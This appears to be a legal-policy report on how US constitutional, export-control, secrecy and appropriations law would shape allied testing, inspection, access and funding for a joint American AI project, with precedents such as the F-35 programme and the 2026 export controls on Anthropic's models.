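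A binding agreement could improve Britain's position. The United States could promise not to obstruct testing once its own agencies had had access to a model for, say, 30 days, the maximum period of early government access in the June executive order. That would meet the American security concern and still give Britain a date to rely on. But like a promised veto, the commitment would probably be unenforceable in an American court. A statute could go further and direct the Commerce Department to let the British institute test alongside the department's own experts. The British and American institutes have already examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems together, according to NIST. The developer might also need an export licence, depending on what the testers received.

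Britain could also use its own law, for example by requiring tests before companies sell a model there. This would depend less on American permission, but a developer could avoid the test by staying out of the British market, and the United States could still restrict the model's export.

### Inspecting a company's data centre

Allies cannot check some promises by testing a model remotely. If the project agreed not to train models above a certain size, for example, allies might want to count chips or read power records. The Energy Department can admit inspectors to a site it owns and controls, subject to secrecy rules. A company's site is different because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The amendment restrains the American government and not Britain's, but it would almost certainly apply if American law forced a company to let British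 inspectors in.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one, but the government did not have to show that the business had probably broken the law. It could get an **administrative warrant** by showing that it had chosen the site under a general, neutral plan.

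The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although cities have regulated them for centuries. AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation, so courts could strike down a statute that allowed surprise inspections without warrants. The Court also held in *Patel* that when officials demand a business's records, the business must ordinarily have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Congress could probably require a company to hand over test results or training logs on those terms, which would intrude less than entering the building.

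A federal project could avoid most of the legal difficulty of allied inspections by having companies consent to them by contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor who had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts could not then object to the inspection, though it later vacated the judgment on other grounds. A company that wanted federal computing time could likewise agree to admit allied inspectors. The contract should define which rooms and records they may see, because consent covers only what the company agreed to.

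An inspection right might also require the government to compensate the company being inspected. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken growers' property by requiring them to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The majority said governments may still require reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Occasional allied visits required as a condition of a licence or contract would probably fit that exception, but a permanent allied office inside a company's data centre might not.

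### How two arms-control laws handle inspectors

Congress has already written inspection rules for foreign visitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose international inspectors troubled Yoo, lets a government take account of constitutional limits on searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 sets out the American procedure:

1. The US government asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason.
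2. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government asks a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant and explains why the inspectors' organisation chose the site.
3. If another country has demanded a "challenge" inspection because it suspects cheating, and the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant. That requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a violation.

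The third step could cause trouble for an AI agreement. An ally with a strong but secret reason for suspicion might be unwilling to show the evidence to an American judge, who would then have to refuse the warrant. The treaty would still oblige the United States to provide as much access as its constitution allowed.

The act also protects companies after inspectors arrive. Inspectors may not send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A comparable rule for AI might keep test data on American computers. A company can also sue the US government if an inspector steals its trade secrets. Another provision forbids the government to make contractors give up constitutional rights for the convention's purposes, although contracts may include clauses about complying with the convention. An AI statute that relied on contractual consent would need to avoid copying that restriction too broadly.

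Under the act, the president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such general exception, so a refusal could comply with US law and still violate the convention.

The United States avoided that conflict in its **additional protocol** with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The protocol took effect in 2009 and gives inspectors wider access to nuclear-related information and places. Under its national-security exclusion, the United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to related places and information. The United States decides when the exclusion applies, so using it does not breach the agreement. Inspectors can visit other private sites with the owner's consent or an administrative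 warrant.

The exclusion makes sense for nuclear inspections because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons and accepted the protocol largely to encourage other countries to accept it too. It would defeat much of the purpose of inspecting a joint AI project, because a model that can break into military networks has obvious national-security significance. The allies would do better with **managed access**, which both nuclear and chemical inspections use. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or limit where inspectors go, but it tries to answer their questions another way. For example, inspectors could confirm how many chips a training run used without seeing the model's weights.

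Such inspectors would only report what they found. Yoo's objection to their appointment would be much stronger if an American official had to shut down a data centre whenever the inspectors reported a violation.

### Can Congress forbid or require these contacts?

Congress might try to stop a president from consulting Britain, or to require allied testing that the president opposes. Executive-branch lawyers say that diplomacy belongs to the president alone, in which case Congress could do neither.

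The closest precedent is a dispute over a 2011 law that barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral contacts with China. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the ban was unconstitutional where it stopped officials from conducting diplomacy for the president, and the science office went ahead with meetings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on them. No court resolved the disagreement.

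Galbraith (2022), in *The Runaway Presidential Power over Diplomacy*, argues that OLC has stretched the president's power over diplomacy too far. She divides it into five powers. Two of them, representing the country abroad and recognising foreign governments, are well established but narrow. The other three, which she considers deeply contested, are the executive branch's claims to exclusive control over what diplomats say, who conducts diplomacy and who may see diplomatic information. These three are the ones that matter for allied oversight, because Congress might want to require consultation with Britain, name the agency that handles it, or demand copies of the inspectors' reports.

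She argues that Congress used to have more control, often setting the aims of negotiations and supervising the foreign work of mainly domestic agencies. It also claimed a say over American participation in international organisations as a condition of its support. She argues that OLC reads early sources selectively in its opinions and leaves out much of this practice.

Galbraith proposes a middle course, in which the president would still run negotiations but Congress could set their objectives. Where Congress would not otherwise get to approve the result, it could also dictate some outcomes, such as American votes in international organisations. Congress would have the same authority over a domestic agency's work abroad as over its work at home. This would give Congress more control over an AI project, because the Commerce and Energy Departments mainly do domestic work. For example, Congress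 could pass a statute requiring or forbidding Commerce to share test results with Britain.

The executive branch can reasonably reply that other governments need to know who speaks for the United States, and that negotiations often depend on secrecy. But these arguments are more convincing for a confidential conversation with a prime minister than for routine technical cooperation between two testing institutes. The Supreme Court has not accepted OLC's broad position, since *Zivotofsky* covered only recognition.

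Congress's position is probably strongest when it regulates access to models and sites, and weakest when it tries to control conversations. A law barring the energy secretary from giving a federally owned model to foreign testers would mainly govern federal property, while one barring the secretary from discussing the model with British officials would look much more like control of diplomacy. Galbraith notes that even the executive branch accepts Congress's power over how most international commitments are carried out at home.

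Winning the constitutional argument might not be enough, because an administration can follow OLC's advice unless a court or Congress stops it. Galbraith suggests that Congress write statutes that end related funding if the executive branch disregards a condition. For example, Congress could make part of an AI project's budget depend on letting Britain's institute test each model. The president could still refuse, but the project would lose that money.

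## What may be shown or handed to allies under export-control and secrecy law?

To test a model or make an informed decision about it, an ally needs access to test reports, a running model, training code or the weights. Four bodies of law limit that access. For an unclassified civilian model, federal departments can permit nearly all of it without going to Congress. Nuclear-weapons data is the main exception, and large transfers of military technology are a partial one.

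| Body of law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Who can permit a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act and Commerce Department rules | Companies, universities and individuals; federal agencies have a broad exception | Most American goods, software and technology, with stricter rules for a list of sensitive items | The Commerce Department |
| Arms Export Control Act and State Department rules | Anyone who exports military items; government sales follow separate procedures | Defence articles, technical data and help with using them | The State Department, after notice to Congress for large transfers |
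| Atomic Energy Act | Everyone, including federal officials | Restricted Data, mainly on nuclear weapons and materials | The Energy or Defense Department, under an agreement that Congress had a chance to block |
| Classification orders and disclosure policy | Officials, contractors and others with authorised access | Information the government controls and has classified | The responsible department, under the president's rules |

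### Commercial technology

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. Most unlisted items can go to Britain or Japan without one. But the bureau can require a licence at any time by sending a company a private "is informed" letter.

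The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this **deemed export** as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

Under *§ 734.15* of the same regulations, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in conversation or writing. Letting a British visitor read controlled training code over an engineer's shoulder is therefore an export to Britain, though a visitor who only walks past a rack of servers has probably received nothing.

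License Exception GOV, in *§ 740.11*, allows certain exports to agencies of cooperating governments without an individual licence. An older FAQ from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists France, South Korea, Sweden and Singapore among them. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably use the exception for official work because it is part of a government department, but a British AI company could not.

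### Are model weights on the control list?

No entry on the Commerce Department's list currently names model weights, though one did for a while. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A licence exception would have covered recipients based in 18 close partners, including Britain and Japan.

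In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it only stopped enforcing it. GAO found a year later that the rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally repealed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, and the bureau announced no replacement.

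The government can still control weights. Copying them to a computer in London is an export, and the bureau could restrict it by listing weights again or by writing to the company that holds them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download generally fall outside the regulations.

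The November rule mainly concerns chips, but it could affect where a joint project puts its computers. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States and whoever exports or transfers the chips meets reporting conditions. The rule covers Singapore even though it is a member of Pax Silica. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China, so an allied host would have to keep track of its other customers.

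### The Fable and Mythos directive

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models were the first the government used to restrict access to an AI model, and they applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

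On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model for cyberattacks. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

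Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

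The military-intelligence rule is a poor basis for a ban on every foreigner, because most foreigners have no connection to the military-intelligence agencies it targets. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to impose a worldwide licence requirement. The rule also makes most licence exceptions unavailable, so British officials could not simply have relied on licence exception GOV.

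On June 26 Lutnick first eased the licence requirement for Mythos 5, exempting certain US "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

By then the government was facing a lawsuit, which Legion LegalTech, an American maker of software for lawyers, had filed in a federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued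 that no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would therefore probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted wholly outside his powers or violated the Constitution.

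The court never ruled. On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, even for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm.

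### Is using a hosted model an export?

Because Legion dropped its case, no court has decided whether someone who types a question into a model on an American server receives an export. The text of the regulations suggests that they do not, because the user sees an answer but not the weights or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

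Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to an AI model with access to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which people write, but not object code, which computers run. Sharing object code is not a deemed export even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. The government might argue that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. The essay responds that distillation is also a slow and indirect way to extract technology, so the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export either.

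The bureau's own practice also supports Legion's side. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export, as long as they received no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). It was still a bill in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. The House probably would not have needed the bill if the bureau already had this power, though courts are wary of reading much into a bill that has not become law.

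The government has a better argument about the model's answers than about the model itself. Under the regulations, technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might therefore be technology, and the user plainly receives them. This argument is persuasive for particular dangerous answers, but much weaker as a reason to block every answer to every foreigner, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

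Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives a more practical defence. If officials think foreigners could unlock a cyber weapon, it is cautious to suspend access before settling the technical dispute. This does not establish that using the model was an export, though it may be sensible policy.

In November the bureau restricted remote computing more conventionally, by requiring licences for the chips that go into certain data centres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the bureau's old position on remote access. Hosted access for allies is therefore probably not an export under current rules. But a company that receives a letter like the one Anthropic received is likely to obey it long before a court rules on the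 matter.

### Military technology

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 covers "defence articles" and "defence services". The State Department lists the articles, which include software and technical data, and courts may not review its decision to list an item. Even teaching a foreign officer to use a weapon can be a defence service.

A general-purpose AI model is probably not a defence article, even if soldiers use it to write reports, but a version the Pentagon adapted to guide missiles probably would be. American engineers might need approval to help British officers connect an ordinary model to a missile system, because the help could be a defence service even if the model itself is not a defence article.

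The president must notify Congress before approving arms sales above certain values. The waiting period is usually 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners, including Japan and Australia, and 30 days for most other countries. Congress can block a sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

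**Retransfer consent** matters more for shared custody. A country that receives defence articles from the US government must agree not to pass them on, or use them for other purposes, without American consent. If Britain held the weights of a military model, it could not give Japan a copy without that consent, even if Japan belonged to the same project.

Australia and Britain have easier access through AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. In December 2023 Congress provided for licence-free defence trade with both countries once their export controls were comparable to American ones, and the State Department's exemption took effect in September 2024. The exemption covers approved users and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. Japan has no such exemption. To grant one, a president would need a new statute or a binding agreement in which Japan adopted comparable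 controls.

The arms rules are also stricter about past citizenship. They treat releasing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to every country where that person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, while the Commerce rules count only the most recent one. Showing controlled commercial code to a British engineer who was once a Chinese citizen would be an export to Britain, but showing the same engineer missile software could also count as an export to China, which is under an American arms embargo.

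### Nuclear-weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act protects **Restricted Data**, which is information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of their key materials, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information the government has declassified is excluded. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is protected without anyone having to classify it first.

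The Atomic Energy Act binds private citizens too. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author said he had used no classified documents. The government abandoned the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the act can constitutionally bar such publication.

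Restricted Data could become a problem for a federal AI project, because Los Alamos and Sandia work on nuclear weapons and take part in the Genesis Mission. If engineers trained a model on warhead simulations, its weights might contain Restricted Data that a user could extract with the right question. No court has considered whether such weights are themselves Restricted Data, but a careful department would treat them that way.

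The president cannot waive the Atomic Energy Act's rules for an ally. Before sharing data the act restricts, the United States must make an agreement for cooperation and submit it to Congress, which has 60 days to block a military agreement by joint resolution. The act allows the government to share weapon-design data only with a country that has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons.

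Britain is eligible to receive US nuclear weapon design data. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that year, which they extended indefinitely in 2024. Japan cannot receive this data, however close the alliance, because it has no nuclear weapons. A project that included both Britain and Japan would have to keep the data out of any model they shared.

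### Classified information

The president has much more freedom with ordinary classified information. A 2009 executive order sets the main rules, and a president can replace it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority to control access to national-security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. The case concerned an employee's security clearance, so this remark does not settle how far Congress may regulate such access.

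Under the 2009 order, the government may classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A private company's model therefore does not become classified merely because it is dangerous, though a model the company built for the Energy Department could be classified.

Officials who want to share classified military information with an ally follow the National Disclosure Policy. They must decide that disclosure would benefit the United States and that the ally would protect the information about as well as the United States does. The ally usually also signs a general security agreement, as Britain and Japan have done. Intelligence agencies have their own disclosure rules under the director of national intelligence. It is a crime for a federal employee to give classified information to a foreign government's representative without authorisation from the president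 or the head of the employee's department.

Hosted access is less of a safeguard under secrecy law than under export-control law, because secrecy law protects information in any form. If a model can reproduce classified material from its training data, a British tester may receive that material just by typing questions.

### Federal agencies and their contractors

The permission needed for a transfer can depend on whether the Energy Department or one of its contractors makes it. The GOV exception lets a federal agency export items for its own official use, or to carry out a lawful programme with a foreign government. It also covers contractor staff who give the agency scientific or technical support while carrying out their contract duties, which should help at the contractor-run national laboratories.

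A company that sells the department software or computing time is in a weaker position. Centre Law Group explains that contractors must follow the export rules unless an exception such as GOV applies. If OpenAI supplied a model to a federal project and then separately sent the weights to London, the contract alone would not exempt it from needing a licence. The State Department's arms rules have a similar exemption for transfers by or for federal agencies. Under either set of rules, it would be safer for the contracting department to direct the transfer in writing.

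The government's exceptions do not override other statutes. Officials and contractors must both obey the limits on Restricted Data, and contractors cannot decide for themselves to show an ally classified information. If an ally owned shares in a contractor that handled such information, further security rules would apply.

The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises it. If the Commerce Department received a company's model weights under a testing agreement, it might not need an export licence to send them to Britain's AI Security Institute, but it would still need the company's consent or some other legal authority.

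### What would British engineers need?

Suppose the Energy Department owns an unclassified, general-purpose model that a contractor trained and now runs. Engineers from Britain's AI Security Institute want to have a copy of the weights in London, read the training code at an American laboratory, and use the hosted model through an account. The Commerce Department has sent no special letter.

| Request | How export law treats it | Permission for this model | Extra permission for a military or classified version |
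|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in London | An export | The Energy Department's consent; probably no licence | State Department approval or the AUKUS exemption; disclosure approval if classified |
| Training code at the laboratory | A deemed export to Britain | The code owner's consent; a licence if the code reveals listed technology and no exception applies | The same, with a check on every citizenship an engineer has held |
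| An account on the hosted model | Probably not an export | The Energy Department's consent and the contractor's cooperation | Disclosure approval if answers could reveal classified information; perhaps State Department approval for military technical data |

The training code could be the hardest of the three to obtain, although the weights are more powerful. The contractor may use the same code for its commercial models and refuse to show it to outsiders. The code might also reveal listed technology, such as methods for running certain advanced chips. By contrast, the department could authorise or close the hosted account in an afternoon.

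If the commerce secretary sent the contractor a letter like the one to Anthropic, the US government would say that all three requests needed a licence. Britain would have a good argument that the hosted account did not need one. If the model had learned nuclear-weapon designs, the engineers would also need approval under the Mutual Defence Agreement for all three requests.

### How much can the president permit without Congress?

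Supporters of a joint project could fairly argue that the executive branch controls most of these barriers. The Commerce Department can grant licences, create exceptions and take items off its list without a vote in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *The Month in International Trade* (2026) reports that the department eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. The president can also declassify most information or approve its disclosure to an ally.

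The claim is less accurate for military technology. The State Department can license individual transfers, but Congress must receive notice of the largest ones. Congress must also receive at least 30 days' notice before the department removes an item from its arms list. A general exemption for Japan would need the binding agreement or statute described above.

A president can share Restricted Data under an existing agreement, such as the one with Britain, but a new agreement must go before Congress. Japan could receive weapon designs only if the law changed. A president also cannot simply order officials to give away a company's trade secrets, because the Trade Secrets Act requires legal authority for the disclosure.

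Permissions that need no vote in Congress are also easy to withdraw. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to new models in September 2026 after a White House request, without any published change in the export rules. Congress could make allies' access more secure by writing a licence exemption for the project's members into law, as it did for AUKUS. The statute could also list the grounds on which the Commerce Department may suspend access and set a deadline for restoring it.

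## Can allies help pay, and can the United States promise them money?

If Japan offered $20 billion to buy computing for a federal AI project, the Energy Department would normally have to hand the money to the Treasury, and the project could not spend it until Congress passed a law allowing it. A statute can let a department keep foreign contributions, but the existing statutes best suited to a large joint project are for defence equipment. The United States can also promise its own money, though a multi-year promise usually depends on what Congress later agrees to spend.

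### Congress's control of the Treasury

The Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder had asked a navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, received out-of-date advice and earned too much. The Supreme Court held that the clause barred judges from ordering the government to pay a benefit the statute denied him, even though an official had misled him. An ally that relied on an energy secretary's promise of money would face the same problem if Congress had not appropriated it.

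Congress has wide freedom in how it appropriates money. In the Supreme Court case *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), lenders challenged the Bureau's funding, which it draws from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without a yearly vote in Congress. The Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two, holding that a valid appropriation needs only a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending for designated purposes.

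Congress could therefore give an AI project standing funding. The Constitution limits appropriations to "raise and support Armies" to two years, but the Justice Department concluded in 1904 that this limit does not cover military equipment. The limit probably would not prevent longer funding for an AI project at the Pentagon.

Keeping the money in a separate account would not avoid the Appropriations Clause. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024), the Court applied the clause to the Federal Reserve's money, which is not technically part of the Treasury, although any surplus must go there. Japan's contribution to the Energy Department would also belong in the Treasury unless a statute provided otherwise.

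Congress enforces the clause through several general statutes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* describes. Four rules matter most here:

- The **Miscellaneous Receipts Act** requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable.
- The **purpose statute** lets an agency spend an appropriation only on the objects for which Congress made it. The Energy Department could not use money for nuclear clean-up to train a language model.
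- The **Antideficiency Act** forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress appropriates it. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime, though no official appears ever to have been convicted.
- The **rule against augmentation** stops an agency from supplementing its appropriation with outside money unless a statute allows it. GAO, Congress's auditor, bases the rule on the idea that an appropriation also sets the maximum size of a programme.

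The Iran-Contra affair shows why Congress worries about foreign money. In 1984 Congress barred American defence and intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. President Reagan's staff encouraged Saudi Arabia to pay instead, which gave the rebels $32 million. Officials argued that the money had never belonged to the United States, but a congressional investigation concluded that this kind of fundraising undermined Congress's control of spending. If Congress refused to fund a large AI training run, a president who asked Japan to pay for it would face the same objection.

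### Where Japan's $20 billion could go

The offer could reach the project in several ways. In each case, what Japan receives in return affects which law applies.

| How Japan contributes | Can the project use it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, with no special statute | Only after Congress appropriates it | The money goes into the Treasury's general fund |
| A gift to the Energy Department | Yes | Japan cannot demand anything in return |
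| Payment for research at a national laboratory | Yes, for the research Japan ordered | Japan is a customer, with no say over the wider project |
| A share of a joint defence project | Yes | The project must develop or buy defence equipment |
| Use of computers that Japan owns | Yes | Japan must consent, and export rules may apply |
| A payment into a fund that Congress creates | Yes, on the terms Congress sets | It needs a new statute |

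A statute already lets the Energy Department accept gifts of money and spend them on its work, so gifts look like the easiest way for allies to help pay. But a gift is given without anything in return, so if Japan wanted a third of the computing time or a seat on the board, its payment would look more like a purchase. Graduate School USA's training guide *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations* warns that accepting a gift that carries future obligations may violate the Antideficiency Act unless Congress has approved it.

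The amount is also a problem, because $20 billion is more than twice the yearly budget of the department's Office of Science. A general gift statute states no upper limit, but opponents would argue that Congress never meant it to let a foreign government pay for a programme of this size.

If the Pentagon ran the project, it would have better legal tools. Section 27 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the president make agreements for jointly managed projects with NATO members and other friendly countries. Each participant pays an equitable share of the full cost, in money, defence articles or defence services, and receives an equitable share of the results. The United States can sign contracts on the other participants' behalf without charging its own appropriations, as long as they agree to provide the money before payments are due.

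Other federal statutes let the defence secretary make cooperative research agreements and add foreign contributions to the Pentagon's own funds. They would solve most of the accounting problem, because the Pentagon could spend Japan's share on the project without a new appropriation.

Section 27 is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, however. It covers research on "certain defense articles", and a model that writes reports and software probably isn't one. For countries outside NATO, such as Japan, the project must also aim to improve conventional defences. A shared missile-tracking system would probably qualify, but a civilian laboratory trying to build the world's most capable model probably would not. The president must also send Congress a detailed description of the project and its costs at least 30 days before signing.

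Japan could buy the computers itself instead of giving the United States money. The Energy Department may use a foreign government's facilities with that government's consent, so Japan could build a data centre and reserve part of it for the project. Japan would keep control of the machines and could withdraw them. But the department could not get around the law by having Japan pay the department's own bills. In *Scheduled Airlines Traffic Offices v. Department of Defense* (1996), a federal appeals court held that fees the Pentagon had earned from travel agents belonged in the Treasury, so the Pentagon could not tell the agents to pay them into recreation funds for soldiers.

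For a permanent partnership, the cleanest solution is a **revolving fund**, which keeps the money it receives and can spend it again. Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund* explains that the statute creating such a fund is a permanent appropriation, so the Miscellaneous Receipts Act does not apply. Congress could let allies pay into an AI fund and list what the project may buy. It could leave the details to the energy secretary, since, as *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) observes, appropriations law allows very broad delegations to the executive branch. Congress could also require the secretary to consult the contributors about spending. Property law would determine whether allies could own what the fund bought.

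Paying a large sum does not by itself give an ally much control. Under a 2025 investment memorandum published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the US president selects the investments on the recommendation of a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary. Japan would have to negotiate for more influence over an AI project before paying.

### Why American promises depend on later budgets

Suppose the United States promised to spend $10 billion a year for five years in return for Japan's $20 billion. An official who signed that promise unconditionally would violate the Antideficiency Act unless Congress had already appropriated the whole $50 billion. American agreements therefore usually make payments "subject to the availability of funds". For example, the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station makes each partner's financial obligations subject to that partner's own funding procedures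 and the availability of appropriated money.

The ITER fusion project in France shows how much an ally can lose under such a promise. The United States agreed to contribute about one eleventh of the construction cost in equipment and cash, through the Energy Department, and the agreement took effect in October 2007. Two months later Congress provided only $10.7 million of the $160 million the president had requested for the coming year. The other members could not make Congress appropriate the rest.

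Congress can make a promise more reliable by appropriating several years' money at once. In 2022 it provided $50 billion over five years to support chip making and research in the United States. If it did the same for a joint AI project, officials could sign long contracts for chips and electricity using money already appropriated. A treaty approved by the Senate could not provide that money by itself, because the House must also vote on the appropriation.

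The Antideficiency Act also restricts promises to cover losses. Japan might want the United States to pay for any damage if someone stole a shared model and used it to attack Japanese banks. GAO has long treated an open-ended promise of this kind as a violation of the act, because nobody can know whether the appropriation will cover the cost. The agreement would need a fixed limit on compensation, with money set aside to cover it, or a statute authorising the compensation.

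### What F-35 partners bought

The F-35 fighter programme is the best precedent for a large American technology project that allies help pay for. Eight countries joined the United States to develop the aircraft: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Denmark, Norway, Canada and Australia. Section 27 provided the legal authority. The partners pledged about $4.5 billion, including about $2 billion from Britain, towards a development phase then expected to cost about $33 billion.

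GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) reports that partner governments' money bought them influence over the aircraft's requirements, access to programme data and posts for their staff in the programme office. They also attended senior management meetings, where they could sometimes influence decisions. Their companies could compete for contracts, but the agreements did not guarantee each country work in proportion to its payment. The partners did not have to share cost increases, and GAO warned that the United States might have to pay almost all of any increase. Development eventually cost more than $50 billion.

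The partners gained a more formal role in the production phase. Britain signed a memorandum covering production, maintenance and further development in December 2006, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*, and the other partners signed around the same time. The memorandum gave each country a representative on an executive steering board that works by consensus. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), which revised each country's planned aircraft purchases, names the defence ministries of all nine countries. Under a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, the board also approves the procedures countries use to submit their orders.

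This is shared management, and Congress authorised it in advance. But the board oversees a shared purchasing programme, and each government still decides how to use its own aircraft. A similar board for AI could allocate computing time and set a testing schedule. The F-35 is a much weaker precedent for letting a board decide whether the American government may release or use a model.

Paying also did not give the partners access to the most sensitive technology. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the source code that controls the aircraft, not even Britain, which had asked for more independence in maintaining and modifying its jets. Allies that paid for a model's training could similarly receive hosted access and test results while the United States kept the weights.

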